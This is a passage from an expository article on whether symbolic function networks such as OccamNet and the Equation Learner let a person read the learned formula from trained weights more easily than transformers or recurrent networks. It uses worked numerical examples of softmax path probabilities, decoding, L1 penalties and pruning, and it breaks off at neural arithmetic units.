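# Reading a Network's Function from Its Weights: Symbolic Function Networks Compared with Transformers and Recurrent Networks

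## The claim and what it means to read weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. In most networks, reading the trained weights tells a person very little about the function they produce. Symbolic function networks are a small family of exceptions. Their units apply named mathematical operations such as addition, sine or maximum, and their weights select or scale the connections between those units. A person can decode the trained weights into a formula. The networks' designers say this makes the learned function easier to inspect than one inside a transformer or a recurrent network, two designs that dominate work on language.

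The plainest published version of the claim is in *OccamLLM*. Dugan, Jiménez-Benetó and colleagues (2024) wanted a language model to hand its arithmetic to a separate component that could represent a choice among mathematical functions. A transformer or recurrent network could have filled this role, but they chose OccamNet, a symbolic function network, because it can process many samples in parallel and is interpretable. They hypothesised that its interpretability would make it easier for another network to control. According to an appendix, a person can tell which functions OccamNet assigns high probability "simply by looking at the weights", while in a transformer or recurrent network the relation between weights and probabilities is far more complex.

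That argument links how easily a person can read the weights to how easily a neural network can set them, though either could be easy without the other. A simple relation between weights and functions might well make both easy, but Dugan and colleagues present the link as a belief. They are firmer about another candidate, an older symbolic function network called the Equation Learner, which they found easily got stuck in local minima, settings that no small adjustment improves. The size of the OccamNet in their main experiments also matters, because it had only one layer and ten operations to choose from, which left little to read.

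Similar claims exist for other symbolic function networks. In *Neural Symbolic Regression that Scales*, Biggio, Bendinelli and colleagues (2021) say that a program can read the Equation Learner's formula from its architecture and weights. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) words the claim most strongly. It says that in a network of logical operations, after a step that makes the weights discrete, "the network weights constitute the formula directly".

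### Weights, layers and sequences

An ordinary feed-forward network works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights W, adds a list of further adjustable numbers b (the biases), and passes every result through a fixed function σ, the activation function:

h_new = σ(W · h_old + b)

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. In a dense layer, every unit receives every number from the previous layer.

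With enough units, a network of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. *Hardware-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Networks with the Exp-Minus-Log Operator* (2026) cites this theorem but notes that the function's "symbolic identity" stays opaque. The network may match a sine curve to five decimal places without containing any part that a reader could identify as a sine.

Recurrent networks and transformers handle sequences, such as the words of a sentence. A recurrent network takes in one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, applying the same weights at every step. For each position in the sequence, a transformer computes how much every other available position should count and mixes in their information accordingly. This is called attention. The attention scores are often called weights too, but they change with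 every input. The claim is about the weights that are set by training and stay fixed afterwards.

### One line, written in two numbers and in thirteen

A model of the form y = wx + b that fits the line y = 2x + 3 ends up with w = 2 and b = 3. Those two numbers define the function, with w as the slope and b as the intercept.

Now take a dense network with four ReLU units that computes the same line. Its output is 4.4 plus the four unit values, each times its own multiplier:

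| Unit value | Multiplier |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU(0.5x + 0.25) | 1.6 |
| ReLU(−0.2x − 0.1) | −4 |
| ReLU(0.8x − 1.2) | 1.5 |
| ReLU(−0.5x + 0.75) | −2.4 |

At x = 1 the first unit gives 0.75 and the last gives 0.25, while the other two give zero. The output is 1.2 − 0.6 + 4.4 = 5, which matches the line. The match is exact for every x because the weights were constructed by hand. Learned weights would usually match the line only roughly, and only over the range of the training examples.

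None of the thirteen numbers is a 2 or a 3, and none corresponds to the slope. Raising the 1.6 to 1.8 puts a bend in the line at x = −0.5 rather than making the whole line steeper.

A reader can still recover the line from the weights. The units switch on or off at x = −0.5 and x = 1.5, which divides the range into three stretches, and adding up the active units on each stretch gives 2x + 3 every time. The two models therefore differ in how much work they take to read. The work is small here because the network has only one input and four units, but the number of pieces to check can grow very quickly with more inputs and layers.

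A symbolic function network could represent the line y = 2x + 3 as a single path, meaning one choice of connections through the network, that multiplies x by 2 and then adds 3. Its primitives, the operations its designer supplies in advance, must include multiplication and addition, and it needs some way to obtain the constants 2 and 3. *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026) describes the general method. The user picks base functions, such as trigonometric or exponential ones, and uses them as activation functions, which may differ between layers. Simpler adjustable functions, ranging from weighted sums to quotients of polynomials, connect the layers.

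These networks usually perform symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits data when the form of the formula is unknown. Ordinary regression starts with a fixed form, such as a straight line, and finds only the numbers in it. In *Deep symbolic regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) define the goal as a short mathematical expression that a scientist can learn from by inspection. Biggio and colleagues note that the search is hard because the number of candidate functions grows exponentially with the length of the expression.

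The choice of primitives also limits what anyone can read out. On one benchmark of twelve equations, three contained terms such as x⁶ that the symbol set of Biggio and colleagues did not cover, so their method could not have returned those three correctly. Similarly, a symbolic function network without a sine among its primitives can at best approximate a sine with other terms, and a reader may mistake that approximation for the law behind the data.

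### Readable, faithful, usable

"Easier to inspect" covers at least three questions, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

Weights are *readable* if a stated procedure turns them into a much shorter formula or program, written in operations that a reader knows. Without the length requirement, every network would qualify, because its layer equations with all the numbers filled in are already a formula. The table above gives that formula for the four-unit network. How much shorter the result must be is unavoidably a judgement.

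A readout, the formula that comes out of the decoding, is *faithful* if it matches what the network computes, including on inputs that nobody has tried. It is automatically faithful when the network runs the same path that the reader decodes. This is no longer guaranteed once someone deletes small weights to get a tidier formula, or fits a formula to the network's outputs without decoding its weights. Suppose a trained network follows 2x + 3 between −1 and 1 and drifts off elsewhere. Then "2x + 3" is a good description of the data but a false description of the network at x = 100. If the network has instead learned 2x + 2.9, a faithful readout contains the 2.9, even if the experimenter hoped for 3.

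The readout is *usable* if a reader can do something with it, such as predict an output, find an error or make a correct change.

These questions overlap with a much-cited set of distinctions from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton complained that papers called their models interpretable without fixing what the word meant, and he separated several meanings. A model has *simulatability* if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. It has *decomposability* if each part, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive explanation. (A further category, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, for example whether it provably reaches a unique solution. A readable set of weights does not settle that either way.)

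The four-unit network has one of these two properties without the other. A person can simulate it by hand in a minute, but none of its units means anything alone. A formula with three hundred terms is the opposite case, at least if its inputs are familiar quantities. Every sine and product in it has a known meaning, but it is too long to work through by hand. Lipton argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, and that a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. By the same reasoning, a network whose activation functions have names is simulatable only if its readout is short.

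Decomposability also requires each input to be meaningful on its own. Named primitives explain the calculations, but they don't explain an input column that is anonymous or heavily processed. Even with clear inputs, a coefficient can mislead. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has indicators for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The weight is easy to read in both cases, but a reader who took it for the effect of the vaccine would be wrong in at least one of them.

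Simulatability and decomposability are both close to what *usable* means here, and people can be tested on both. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that measured each by the rate of correct answers. For simulatability, respondents answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. For decomposability, they answered questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. More often, these properties are only design goals. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes symbolic regression as targeting simulatability because it searches for expressions short enough to inspect.

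Lipton's forms of transparency do not include faithfulness as a separate item, and they do not need to, because a reader who examines the model itself is not relying on a description that could disagree with it. Faithfulness becomes a problem with explanations produced after the fact, which Lipton warned can be both plausible and misleading. A formula read from weights falls between these cases. It is derived from the model itself, but each simplification along the way may make it differ from the model.

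Lipton demanded that anyone who calls a model interpretable define the term. By that standard, the sentence about "looking at the weights" in the OccamLLM paper is a claim that the weights are readable. The hypothesis about control concerns training a second network, and none of the three words describes that.

### Computing the function or writing the formula

"More readable than a transformer" is ambiguous in one more way, which has to do with the transformer's job.

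A transformer or recurrent network may compute the function itself, turning input numbers into an output number with no formula in between. A language model does this when it completes a sum without a calculator, and the dense network with four units did it on a tiny scale. Here the symbolic function network has an obvious advantage in principle, because it provides a formula.

But a transformer or recurrent network can also write out a formula as text, one symbol at a time. Any formula can be written as a sequence of symbols by putting each operation before the things it applies to. For example, the expression sin(x/y) − sin(z), from *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), becomes the sequence minus, sin, divide, x, y, sin, z.

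Petersen and colleagues used a recurrent network to generate formulas. At each step the network assigns a probability to every symbol in its library, and the program draws one. When a formula is complete, an optimiser fits its constants, the program scores it against the data, and training makes the best-scoring formulas more probable. The process starts over for each new dataset. Biggio and colleagues instead trained a transformer once, on about 225 million computer-generated equations. Given new data points, it proposes formulas with placeholders for the constants, and an optimiser fills them in. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains language models for the same task and scores how closely the resulting formula matches the true values at test points. This score depends only on the formula, not on the model's internals.

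In all these systems, the user keeps the formula and can discard the network that produced it. Petersen and colleagues present this as a strength, "entirely bypassing the need to interpret the network itself". The formula is as readable as any from a symbolic function network, and it is trivially faithful because it becomes the model. However, it does not explain how the network that produced it works.

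van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, find this paradoxical. People value symbolic regression for its transparency, yet the models that generate the expressions "often remain black boxes themselves". They opened one up, a transformer of the kind that Biggio and colleagues had introduced, and looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out one identified task. Their test of faithfulness is a precise one. Leave the circuit running, replace the activity of every other component with a stand-in such as its average, and check that the accuracy on the target symbol changes by no more than a set tolerance. They isolated 28 circuits in this way. For the symbol "sin", the candidates had between 52 and 69 components, depending on the search method. That is real progress on where the work happens, but a list of some sixty components is a long way from a formula for how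 the transformer decides to write "sin".

In the OccamLLM paper, Dugan and colleagues compare OccamNet with transformers and recurrent networks, which can also represent probability distributions over symbolic expressions. Since all three can produce formulas, OccamNet's advantage must lie in how easily someone can see which formulas the network favours before it produces any. *OccamNet* (Dugan, Dangovski and colleagues, 2020) had already named a similar key benefit, that the network allows efficient identification of its most probable function, unlike the recurrent network of Petersen and colleagues. In a recurrent network that writes formulas, the probability of each symbol depends on all the symbols before it, and in practice one finds out what the network favours by running it. OccamNet's weights give the probabilities of individual connections directly.

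A scientist who wants one good equation for a dataset may not care about this, because she will check and use the equation itself. It matters more to someone who wants to know which other equations the network assigned high probability, or who has to train a second network to set the first one's weights.

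## How OccamNet's weights specify a formula

Each weight in OccamNet is a score for one possible connection, rather than a multiplier as in an ordinary layer. A higher score makes its connection more probable, and in any single run each input slot of a unit takes its value from exactly one connection. A reader can therefore recover the formula from a trained OccamNet by finding the most probable connections and writing down the operations along them.

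*AI-Assisted Discovery of Quantitative and Formal Models in Social Science* (2022), which applied OccamNet to social data, describes it as a stack of alternating activation and softmax layers. The activation layers hold the operations the user specifies, and the softmax layers hold the scores. Users can build in what they already know through their choice of operations, such as including a sine if they expect a seasonal pattern.

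### Argument nodes and softmax

Each hidden layer has what Dugan and colleagues call an arguments sublayer and an images sublayer. The images sublayer contains the primitives, which act as activation functions. The arguments sublayer contains one node for every input that a primitive needs. Sine needs one, addition needs two, and an if-statement that compares two numbers and returns one of two others needs four. A layer with one sine and one addition therefore has two primitives and three argument nodes. The output is also an argument node, because it takes its value from a single earlier unit.

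Skip connections let an argument node draw on the network's inputs and on every primitive in earlier layers. Without them, every formula from a three-layer network would nest exactly three operations. Because the output node can reach back to the first layer, the network can also produce shorter formulas, and the user doesn't have to know the right depth in advance. Several later units can also reuse the same earlier result. User-supplied constants, such as 1 or π, enter the network as extra inputs.

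Suppose an argument node has n candidate connections with weights w₁ to wₙ. The softmax function turns these weights into probabilities:

p_j = exp(w_j / T) / (exp(w₁ / T) + … + exp(wₙ / T))

The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is a positive number called the temperature, which the user sets for each layer. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the candidate with the highest weight, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The probabilities depend only on the differences between a node's weights, so the reader can interpret a weight only by comparing it with the others at the same node.

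To sample a formula, a program draws one candidate for every argument node and then traces the connections back from the output. It discards any connection that doesn't lead to the output. The remaining connections, or edges, form a path, whose probability is the product of the edge probabilities.

### A network with ten weights

Take a network with a single hidden layer. Its inputs are x and the constant 1, and its primitives are sine and addition. It has ten weights, six leading into the primitives and four into the output:

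| Argument node | Candidates | Weights | Probabilities at temperature 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sine argument | x, 1 | 2, 0 | 0.881, 0.119 |
| First addend | x, 1 | 3, 0 | 0.953, 0.047 |
| Second addend | x, 1 | 0, 2 | 0.119, 0.881 |
| Output | x, 1, sine, sum | 0, 0, 1, 4 | 0.017, 0.017, 0.046, 0.920 |

For the sine argument, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, so x gets 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.881.

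The formula x + 1 needs three edges: the output must take the sum, the first addend must take x and the second must take 1. Its probability is 0.920 × 0.953 × 0.881, or about 0.772. The formula sin(x) needs only two edges and has a probability of about 0.040. The network can produce eight paths in all:

| Formula | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| x + 1 | 0.772 |
| x + x | 0.105 |
| sin(x) | 0.040 |
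| 1 + 1 | 0.038 |
| x | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.017 |
| sin(1) | 0.005 |
| 1 + x | 0.005 |

A person can read the most probable formula from the weights. The largest output weight, 4, belongs to the sum. The largest weight for the first addend is on x and the largest for the second is on 1, which gives x + 1. The second most probable formula, x + x, is nearly as easy to find, since only the second addend changes. A person could not read the dense network with four ReLU units this way.

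But the table has to be read starting from the output. The sine argument's weight on x is 2, as high as the second addend's weight on 1, yet the favoured formula contains no sine. Someone who only scanned the table for large weights would wrongly expect one.

The reader also needs to know the temperature, which changes how strongly the network favours one formula but not the order of the candidates at each node. The same ten weights give x + 1 a probability of 0.977 at temperature 0.5 but only 0.400 at temperature 2. In some experiments, Dugan and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for the hidden layers and 10 for the output. With those settings, the probability of x + 1 here would fall to 0.272, close to the 0.218 for the formula x.

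### Training by sampling

Starting training with equal weights everywhere makes longer formulas less probable. In the small network, x would have a probability of 1/4 and x + 1 only 1/16, because x + 1 needs two more edges. Dugan and colleagues found that this sometimes made complex formulas hard to reach in training, so they devised starting weights that make all formulas equally probable. For the small network, these would be zero everywhere except at the output, where the four weights would be 0, 0, 0.69 and 1.39. Every path would then have probability 1/8, but half of all samples would be sums, because four of the eight paths go through the addition. Their larger networks also sampled primitives with two inputs too often, so they added a setting that moves the starting weights part of the way back towards equality.

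Each training step then works as follows. A program samples a batch of formulas, between 50 and 400 in the smaller experiments, and evaluates each one on the data. A formula f earns a score for each data point with input x and target y:

k = exp(−(f(x) − y)² / 2σ²) / √(2πσ²)

The score is highest when the formula matches the target exactly, and it falls almost to zero once the error is several times σ. The program adds up the scores over the batch of data into a total, K. It keeps the best few formulas, often five or ten, and adjusts the weights to reduce −K · log q, where q is the formula's probability. This makes the best formulas more probable, with larger adjustments for those that fit better. The user has to choose a σ small enough that rough approximations score well below the right answer. But if σ is too small, almost all sampled formulas score near zero and training gets almost no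 signal.

In the small network, a plain gradient step that reinforces x + 1 would change the four output weights in the proportions −0.017, −0.017, −0.046 and +0.080. The sum's weight rises by as much as the other three fall in total, and the changes shrink as the sum's probability approaches 1. The weights of the sine argument do not change, because sine is not on the path. This is one reason a trained network can contain high weights that have nothing to do with its formula.

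The adjustment uses the derivative of the probability, not of the primitives, so the primitives can include functions that grow very fast and operations with jumps or corners, such as an if-statement or a maximum. The Equation Learner, on which OccamNet partly builds, differentiates through its primitives during training. Dugan and colleagues found that doing this with division or sine made training considerably harder.

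Keeping several formulas from each batch, rather than only the best one, lets training use partial answers. Costa, Dangovski and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with the curve x₀x₁ = 1 in *Fast Neural Models for Symbolic Regression at Scale*, an earlier version of the OccamNet paper. The network has to find an expression that equals 1 at every point on the curve. The constant 1 always fits perfectly but is useless. An expression that contains x₀ but not yet x₁ fits worse, but reinforcing it makes x₀x₁ more likely to be sampled later. In one run that they plotted, the probability of the correct formula rose more than a hundredfold before the program first sampled it, because training had reinforced similar formulas that shared its edges.

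This works because each argument node has its own probabilities, which, unlike those in a recurrent network, do not depend on what the program draws elsewhere. This independence lets a person read OccamNet one node at a time, but it also limits which mixtures of formulas the network can represent. For example, the addition unit cannot give x + 1 half the time and 1 + x the other half. Each addend would have to be x half the time and 1 half the time, and because the two are drawn independently, x + x and 1 + 1 would each come up in a quarter of the samples. In the OccamLLM paper, Dugan and colleagues accept this limit because their system needs a single function at a time. They grant that transformers and recurrent networks are good at representing complex mixtures, but they expect the extra capacity to do more harm than good.

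### Where the constants are

The softmax weights determine which operations a formula uses but do not contain its numerical constants. If the user supplies 1, 2 or π as inputs, each constant is another candidate connection. For unknown constants, Dugan and colleagues use primitives with an unspecified constant c, such as c · x, x + c or xᶜ. After sampling a batch of formulas, the program fits the unspecified constants in each one to the data by gradient descent, then scores the formulas and updates the softmax weights as usual. It stores the fitted constants for later use.

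For the line y = 2x + 3 from the previous section, the softmax weights could therefore show that the network multiplies x by one constant and then adds another, but the 2 and the 3 would be in the separate store. A reader would need both the softmax weights and the stored constants to recover the full formula. The constants are easy to read, so this is a minor obstacle, but the phrase "simply by looking at the weights" omits that step.

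Fitted constants are rarely exact. Dugan and colleagues give the example of x raised to the power 0.0001, which should probably be x⁰, or 1. Rounding the exponent makes the formula easier to understand but slightly less faithful to the network.

### Training without sampling

The architecture doesn't require sampling. One could let every connection contribute in proportion to its softmax probability and train the whole network on its prediction error. Dugan and colleagues tried this and report that more connections stayed active, which made the solutions less interpretable. Training also often ended in poor local minima.

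The ten-weight network shows why the result is harder to read. If every connection contributes, the sine argument becomes 0.881x + 0.119 and both addends become similar blends. The output is then roughly

1.003x + 0.871 + 0.046 · sin(0.881x + 0.119)

The weights and primitives are the same as before, but the network no longer computes x + 1 or any other formula in the table. At x = 0 it gives about 0.88 instead of 1. A reader who went by the highest weights would still write down x + 1, which is now slightly wrong. The correct formula has to include every term, as in a dense network.

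OccamNet's readability depends at least as much on each argument node using one connection at a time as on its named primitives, which would not be enough alone. This holds for every sample, even from an untrained network. If the connections were blended instead, the network would give a short formula only if training pushed nearly all the probabilities to 0 or 1.

The evidence that training without sampling usually does worse is thin. Dugan and colleagues report this in a single sentence, without numbers, and their table of variations on the training settings does not include it. Their paper also contains a possible exception. For two image classifiers, they passed the training signal directly through OccamNet, apparently without sampling, since they list no sample size. Both networks ended up with very simple rules, so training without sampling seems able to produce a readable network in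 some cases. The claim that it usually does worse is plausible, but the paper does not show how much worse.

### Finding the most probable formula

After training, someone has to decode the weights. Listing every path and comparing their probabilities works for eight paths but not for large networks. In some experiments on real data, the search space had about 10³⁰ paths.

Dugan and colleagues avoid the listing with dynamic programming, which solves each part of a problem once and stores the answer. The program starts at the inputs, which have probability 1, and works towards the output. At each argument node, it multiplies each candidate's best probability so far by the probability of the edge from that candidate, and keeps only the highest product. At each primitive, it multiplies the results for the primitive's arguments.

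In the ten-weight network, the best sine is sin(x), at 0.881, and the best sum is x + 1, at 0.953 × 0.881 = 0.839. At the output, the program compares four numbers and picks the largest: 0.017 for x, 0.017 for 1, 0.040 for the sine (0.046 × 0.881) and 0.772 for the sum (0.920 × 0.839). It therefore returns the sum. In general, the search takes about as much computation as drawing a sample. The "key benefit" that the OccamNet paper names comes from this search.

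A person reading the weights by eye normally starts at the output and follows the highest weight at each step. This is simpler than the dynamic programme and usually gives the same answer, but not always. Suppose the output node's weights were 0.50 for the sum and 0.45 for x, with the addends as before. Following the highest weight leads to x + 1, whose probability is 0.50 × 0.839, or 0.42. The formula x has probability 0.45, so the dynamic programme would return x instead. The two methods are especially likely to differ when the highest weights lead to a long formula, because each further edge lowers the formula's probability.

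For most of their tests against known formulas, Dugan and colleagues picked the highest weight at each argument node instead of using the exact method. In OccamLLM, they sample 100 formulas and keep the most probable one. All three methods pick the same formula when it has most of the probability. When the best formula has a probability of only 0.01, a batch of 100 samples misses it more than a third of the time.

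### Several paths to one function

The table of eight paths contains only seven functions, since x + 1 and 1 + x are the same. Larger networks have far more of this duplication. With a second layer of sine and addition, the example would have 66 paths, and four of them would give x + 1, because the addition unit in either layer can add x and 1 in either order. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that one function can have many representations in OccamNet, and add that this is true of many other ways of representing functions.

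Because of this duplication, the most probable path, which dynamic programming finds, may not belong to the most probable function. Suppose a two-layer network assigns probability 0.30 to x + 1 through the first addition unit, 0.30 to x + 1 through the second, and 0.35 to sin(x). Dynamic programming returns sin(x), although the network would produce x + 1 in 60 per cent of samples. A reader could correct this by adding the probabilities of equivalent formulas, but she would have to identify them herself because the standard decoding does not.

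Training tends to reduce the problem. The loss function in the OccamLLM paper counts every path that gives the right answer as correct, and it is lowest when all the probability is on one such path. But training doesn't particularly favor the path that a person would find clearest. In a small test, Dugan and colleagues trained OccamNet to fit cos(x) using only sine, addition, division, 2 and π. They expected sin(x + π/2), but every successful run produced sin(2x) / (2 sin(x)), which equals cos(x) wherever it is defined. A reader who had forgotten the double-angle identity might not recognize this formula as a cosine.

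Some readouts also contain unnecessary operations. For example, a formula from one of the real datasets included cos(x₁/x₁), which is just the constant cos(1).

To discourage such results, Dugan and colleagues can subtract penalties from a formula's score. One penalty applies when a computer algebra program can simplify the formula, as it can with x/x. Another applies to operations that are almost trivial on the given data, such as cos(x/2) for x between −1 and 1, where the result stays close to 1. Two smaller penalties count the operations and the constants. Dugan and colleagues introduced the penalties mainly for equations like x₀x₁ = 1, where trivial solutions are a constant risk, and switched them off for most of the ordinary formulas and for the real datasets. So in many of the published runs, the score did not favour the shorter of two equivalent formulas.

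### Reused parts and undecided nodes

The product rule underestimates a formula's probability when the formula uses the same intermediate result twice. For example, a two-layer network can represent (x + 1) + (x + 1) by connecting both inputs of the second addition to the same first-layer addition unit. The program samples the edges into that first unit only once, so their probabilities should be counted once. The standard calculation works forward from the inputs and multiplies in a unit's probability wherever the unit appears, so it counts those edges twice.

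Let the edges into the first addition have a combined probability of 0.839, as in the example, and let the three later edges have 0.7 each. The true probability is 0.343 × 0.839, or 0.288. The estimate is 0.343 × 0.839², or 0.241. If the output node gave the bare formula x a probability of 0.26, the dynamic programme would rank x first, and it would be wrong. (Using an input twice, as in x + x, causes no error, because no edges lead into an input.)

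Dugan and colleagues say that the bias did not substantially affect training, which is plausible because training needs only a rough signal. They do not report how often it changed the final readout. Once a formula's true probability is close to 1, its estimate is also close to 1, so the formula still ranks first. The network in the main OccamLLM experiments could not have this problem because it has one layer, so its output uses a single primitive and nothing is reused.

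Before training has converged, the weights do not specify a single formula. Costa and colleagues define the ideal weights as those that give probability 1 to one formula that matches the target everywhere. With finite weights, softmax can approach this probability but never reach it. The ten-weight network is still some way from it. If a program sampled a new path through the network for every calculation, then at x = 3 it would return 4 in about 78 per cent of runs and 6 in about 10 per cent. The formula "x + 1" describes the network's most common behaviour, but it describes the system faithfully only if the program always uses that path.

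A long formula can be improbable even when each edge on its path is highly probable. If every edge has a probability of 0.95, a path with ten edges has a probability of 0.60 and one with thirty edges has 0.21. Training can end in this state, because Dugan and colleagues stop when the best few samples have all had the same score for 30 rounds in a row. With 50 samples per round and the best five counted, a formula with a probability of 0.3 could easily meet that condition while most samples were still other formulas.

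### The cost of depth

A layer with one sine unit can compute only one sine, so a two-layer network needs two sine units in its first layer to represent sin(x₀) + sin(x₁). To express every formula up to a given depth, a network needs more copies of each primitive in layers further from the output. Dugan and colleagues give the number as A^(L−l) copies in layer l, where L is the number of layers and A is the largest number of inputs any primitive takes.

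With ten primitives that take at most two inputs each, a one-layer network has 10 units and a six-layer network has 630, including 320 in the first layer. If the primitives include the four-input if-statement, the first layer of a three-layer network needs 16 copies of each primitive.

The readout doesn't have to grow with the network, because the reader follows only the connections behind the output. But in a larger network, the right formula is harder to find, and equivalent paths are more likely to split the probability between them. Dugan and colleagues mostly avoided full coverage, typically using two to five layers and giving each layer one or two copies of each primitive they had chosen by hand for the problem. They expect greater depth to cause "significant complications" and say that they have not tested its limits rigorously.

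The OccamNet paper also suggests keeping one copy of each primitive per layer and using more layers than the formula needs. The network can then compute sin(x₀) in the first layer and sin(x₁) in the second, and add them in the third. This avoids the exponential growth in layer size, but it gives every later argument node more candidate inputs.

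## Other symbolic networks and the work needed before their weights can be read

Unlike OccamNet, most symbolic function networks use ordinary weights as multipliers, so all the connections contribute at once. The trained network still computes a formula made of named operations, but it is usually far too long to be useful. The designs differ mainly in how they shorten the formula and in whether the shortened formula still matches the network.

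### Equation Learner networks

Many of these designs start from the Equation Learner (EQL), which Martius and Lampert (2016) built in *Extrapolation and learning equations* by changing the activation functions of a feed-forward network. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums and passes them to units with different functions. Some units take one sum and return it unchanged, or apply a sine, a cosine or an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Others multiply two sums. The last layer is a plain weighted sum. Addition needs no separate unit because the weighted sums already provide it.

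Suppose the data come from y = x₁x₂, and training leaves a one-layer network with these sums:

| Goes into | Weighted sum |
| --- | --- |
| Identity unit | 0.03x₁ − 0.02x₂ + 0.01 |
| Sine unit | 0.04x₁ + 0.05x₂ − 0.02 |
| Product unit, first factor | 0.98x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01 |
| Product unit, second factor | −0.02x₁ + 1.01x₂ − 0.02 |

The output is 0.05 times the identity unit, minus 0.04 times the sine unit, plus 1.01 times the product unit, plus 0.01. Multiplied out, that is roughly

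0.999x₁x₂ − 0.020x₁² + 0.031x₂² − 0.018x₁ + 0.009x₂ + 0.010 − 0.04 sin(0.04x₁ + 0.05x₂ − 0.02)

This readout matches the network apart from rounding, and it stays within 0.06 of x₁x₂ when both inputs are between −1 and 1. But a reader can't tell from it whether the squares and the sine belong to the law or are left over from training. These terms matter more outside the training range. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0, the network gives about −2.2 instead of 0. A second layer would make the readout much harder to interpret, because a product unit there could multiply two seven-term sums like this one and produce up to 49 products.

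Setting every weight below 0.1 to zero leaves only 0.98, 1.01 and 1.01, and the formula becomes 1.00x₁x₂. The cutoff is easy to choose here because the large and small weights are far apart, but training has to create that gap.

### Penalties and pruning

Martius and Lampert create it with an L1 penalty, which adds the sizes of all the weights to the training error:

loss = mean squared error + λ · Σ|w|

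The penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force λ, whatever its size. A weight that contributes little to the fit ends up near zero, while a useful one settles where the penalty balances the improvement in fit, slightly off its true value. For example, if a single weight has a true value of 2 and the squared inputs average 1, the best penalised value is 2 − λ/2. The penalty also tends to trap weights at zero before they can change sign.

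Martius and Lampert train in three phases. They apply no penalty to the weights for the first quarter of training, then apply one until training is 95 per cent complete. In the last phase they remove the penalty, fix every weight with magnitude below 0.001 at zero, and train the others so that they can reach their correct values. On pendulum data, a network trained this way learned the formulas 0.103x₂ and sin(−x₁), where the true coefficient of x₂ was 0.102.

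Their published formulas involve another cutoff, since the drawings of the trained networks leave out every weight below 0.01, ten times the threshold used in training. A connection with a weight of 0.005 can therefore be active in the network but missing from the drawing. This makes the readout an approximation, though the effect is probably small because the noise in their data was about 0.01.

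An L1 penalty is also the same for one sine unit with a weight of 1 as for two identical sine units with weights of 0.5. *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2019) instead uses an L0.5 penalty, which is based on the square roots of the weights' sizes. This penalty is about 1.41 for the two half-weights and 1 for the single weight, so training favours the shorter formula. Much as in the original EQL, the method then sets small weights to zero, freezes them, and fine-tunes the rest without the penalty.

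The length of the resulting formula depends on λ, and nobody knows the right λ beforehand, so researchers usually train many networks and pick one. Martius and Lampert ranked theirs by error on held-out data and by the number of active units, on the principle that the simplest formula that fits is most likely the right one. In at least one case, this led them to select a network with the wrong formula. The true formula contained the product of x₂ and a cosine, which needs two hidden layers and at least six active units. The selected network had one layer and five units, and it approximated the product by adding two waves whose phases shifted with x₂. (For example, sin(θ + 0.4x) − sin(θ − 0.4x) equals 2 sin(0.4x) cos θ, which is close to 0.8x cos θ when x is small.) The formula read from the weights described the network correctly and predicted well even some way outside the training range,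 although it differed from the true one.

Sahoo, Lampert and Martius (2018) reconsidered this choice in *Learning Equations for Extrapolation and Control*. They found that about 40 labelled points from outside the training range were enough to pick out the right network from over a hundred candidates. With those points available, also considering the number of units made the selection worse. They suspect that the number of units is a misleading measure of simplicity, since a correct formula may use a trigonometric identity with more terms.

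They also added division to the EQL. To keep training stable, their division unit returns a/b only when b is above a threshold, and otherwise returns 0. The threshold shrinks during training but is still 0.0001 at test time, so a reader who writes the unit as a/b misses that it returns 0 when b is zero or negative.

Later work moved the pruning into training or made it more systematic. *SymbolNet* (2024) keeps the EQL's layers and adds thresholds that are trained along with the weights. These thresholds remove individual weights, whole inputs and operations, and the pressure to prune adapts until the network reaches the sparsity the user chose. As *CP-Analyses with Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains, pruning replaces a one-input operation such as sine with the identity, and a two-input operation with addition. *PruneSymNet* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats every subnetwork as a candidate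 expression. It prunes greedily, keeping the connection that gives the smallest error at each step. Because greedy choices can lead to a dead end, it follows several candidates in parallel and returns the best one.

*Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* proves that, for a broad class of networks that includes the EQL, fitting with a penalty recovers a law that fits the data in the limit of complete and noiseless measurements, provided the network can express such a law. The recovered law has the parameters that make the penalty smallest. Recovering the one true law also requires that the data determine it uniquely. Real measurements are never complete or noiseless, and the smallest L1 penalty does not always give the shortest formula, so the theorem supports the method in principle but gives little assurance about any particular readout.

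### Weights that act as signs or powers

Neural arithmetic units came from separate work on making networks add and multiply reliably. In 2018, Trask and colleagues introduced the neural arithmetic logic unit. It builds each weight from a formula that favours the values −1, 0 and 1, which correspond to subtracting, ignoring or adding an input. A second part of the unit applies weights of the same kind to the logarithms of the inputs, where adding amounts to multiplying.

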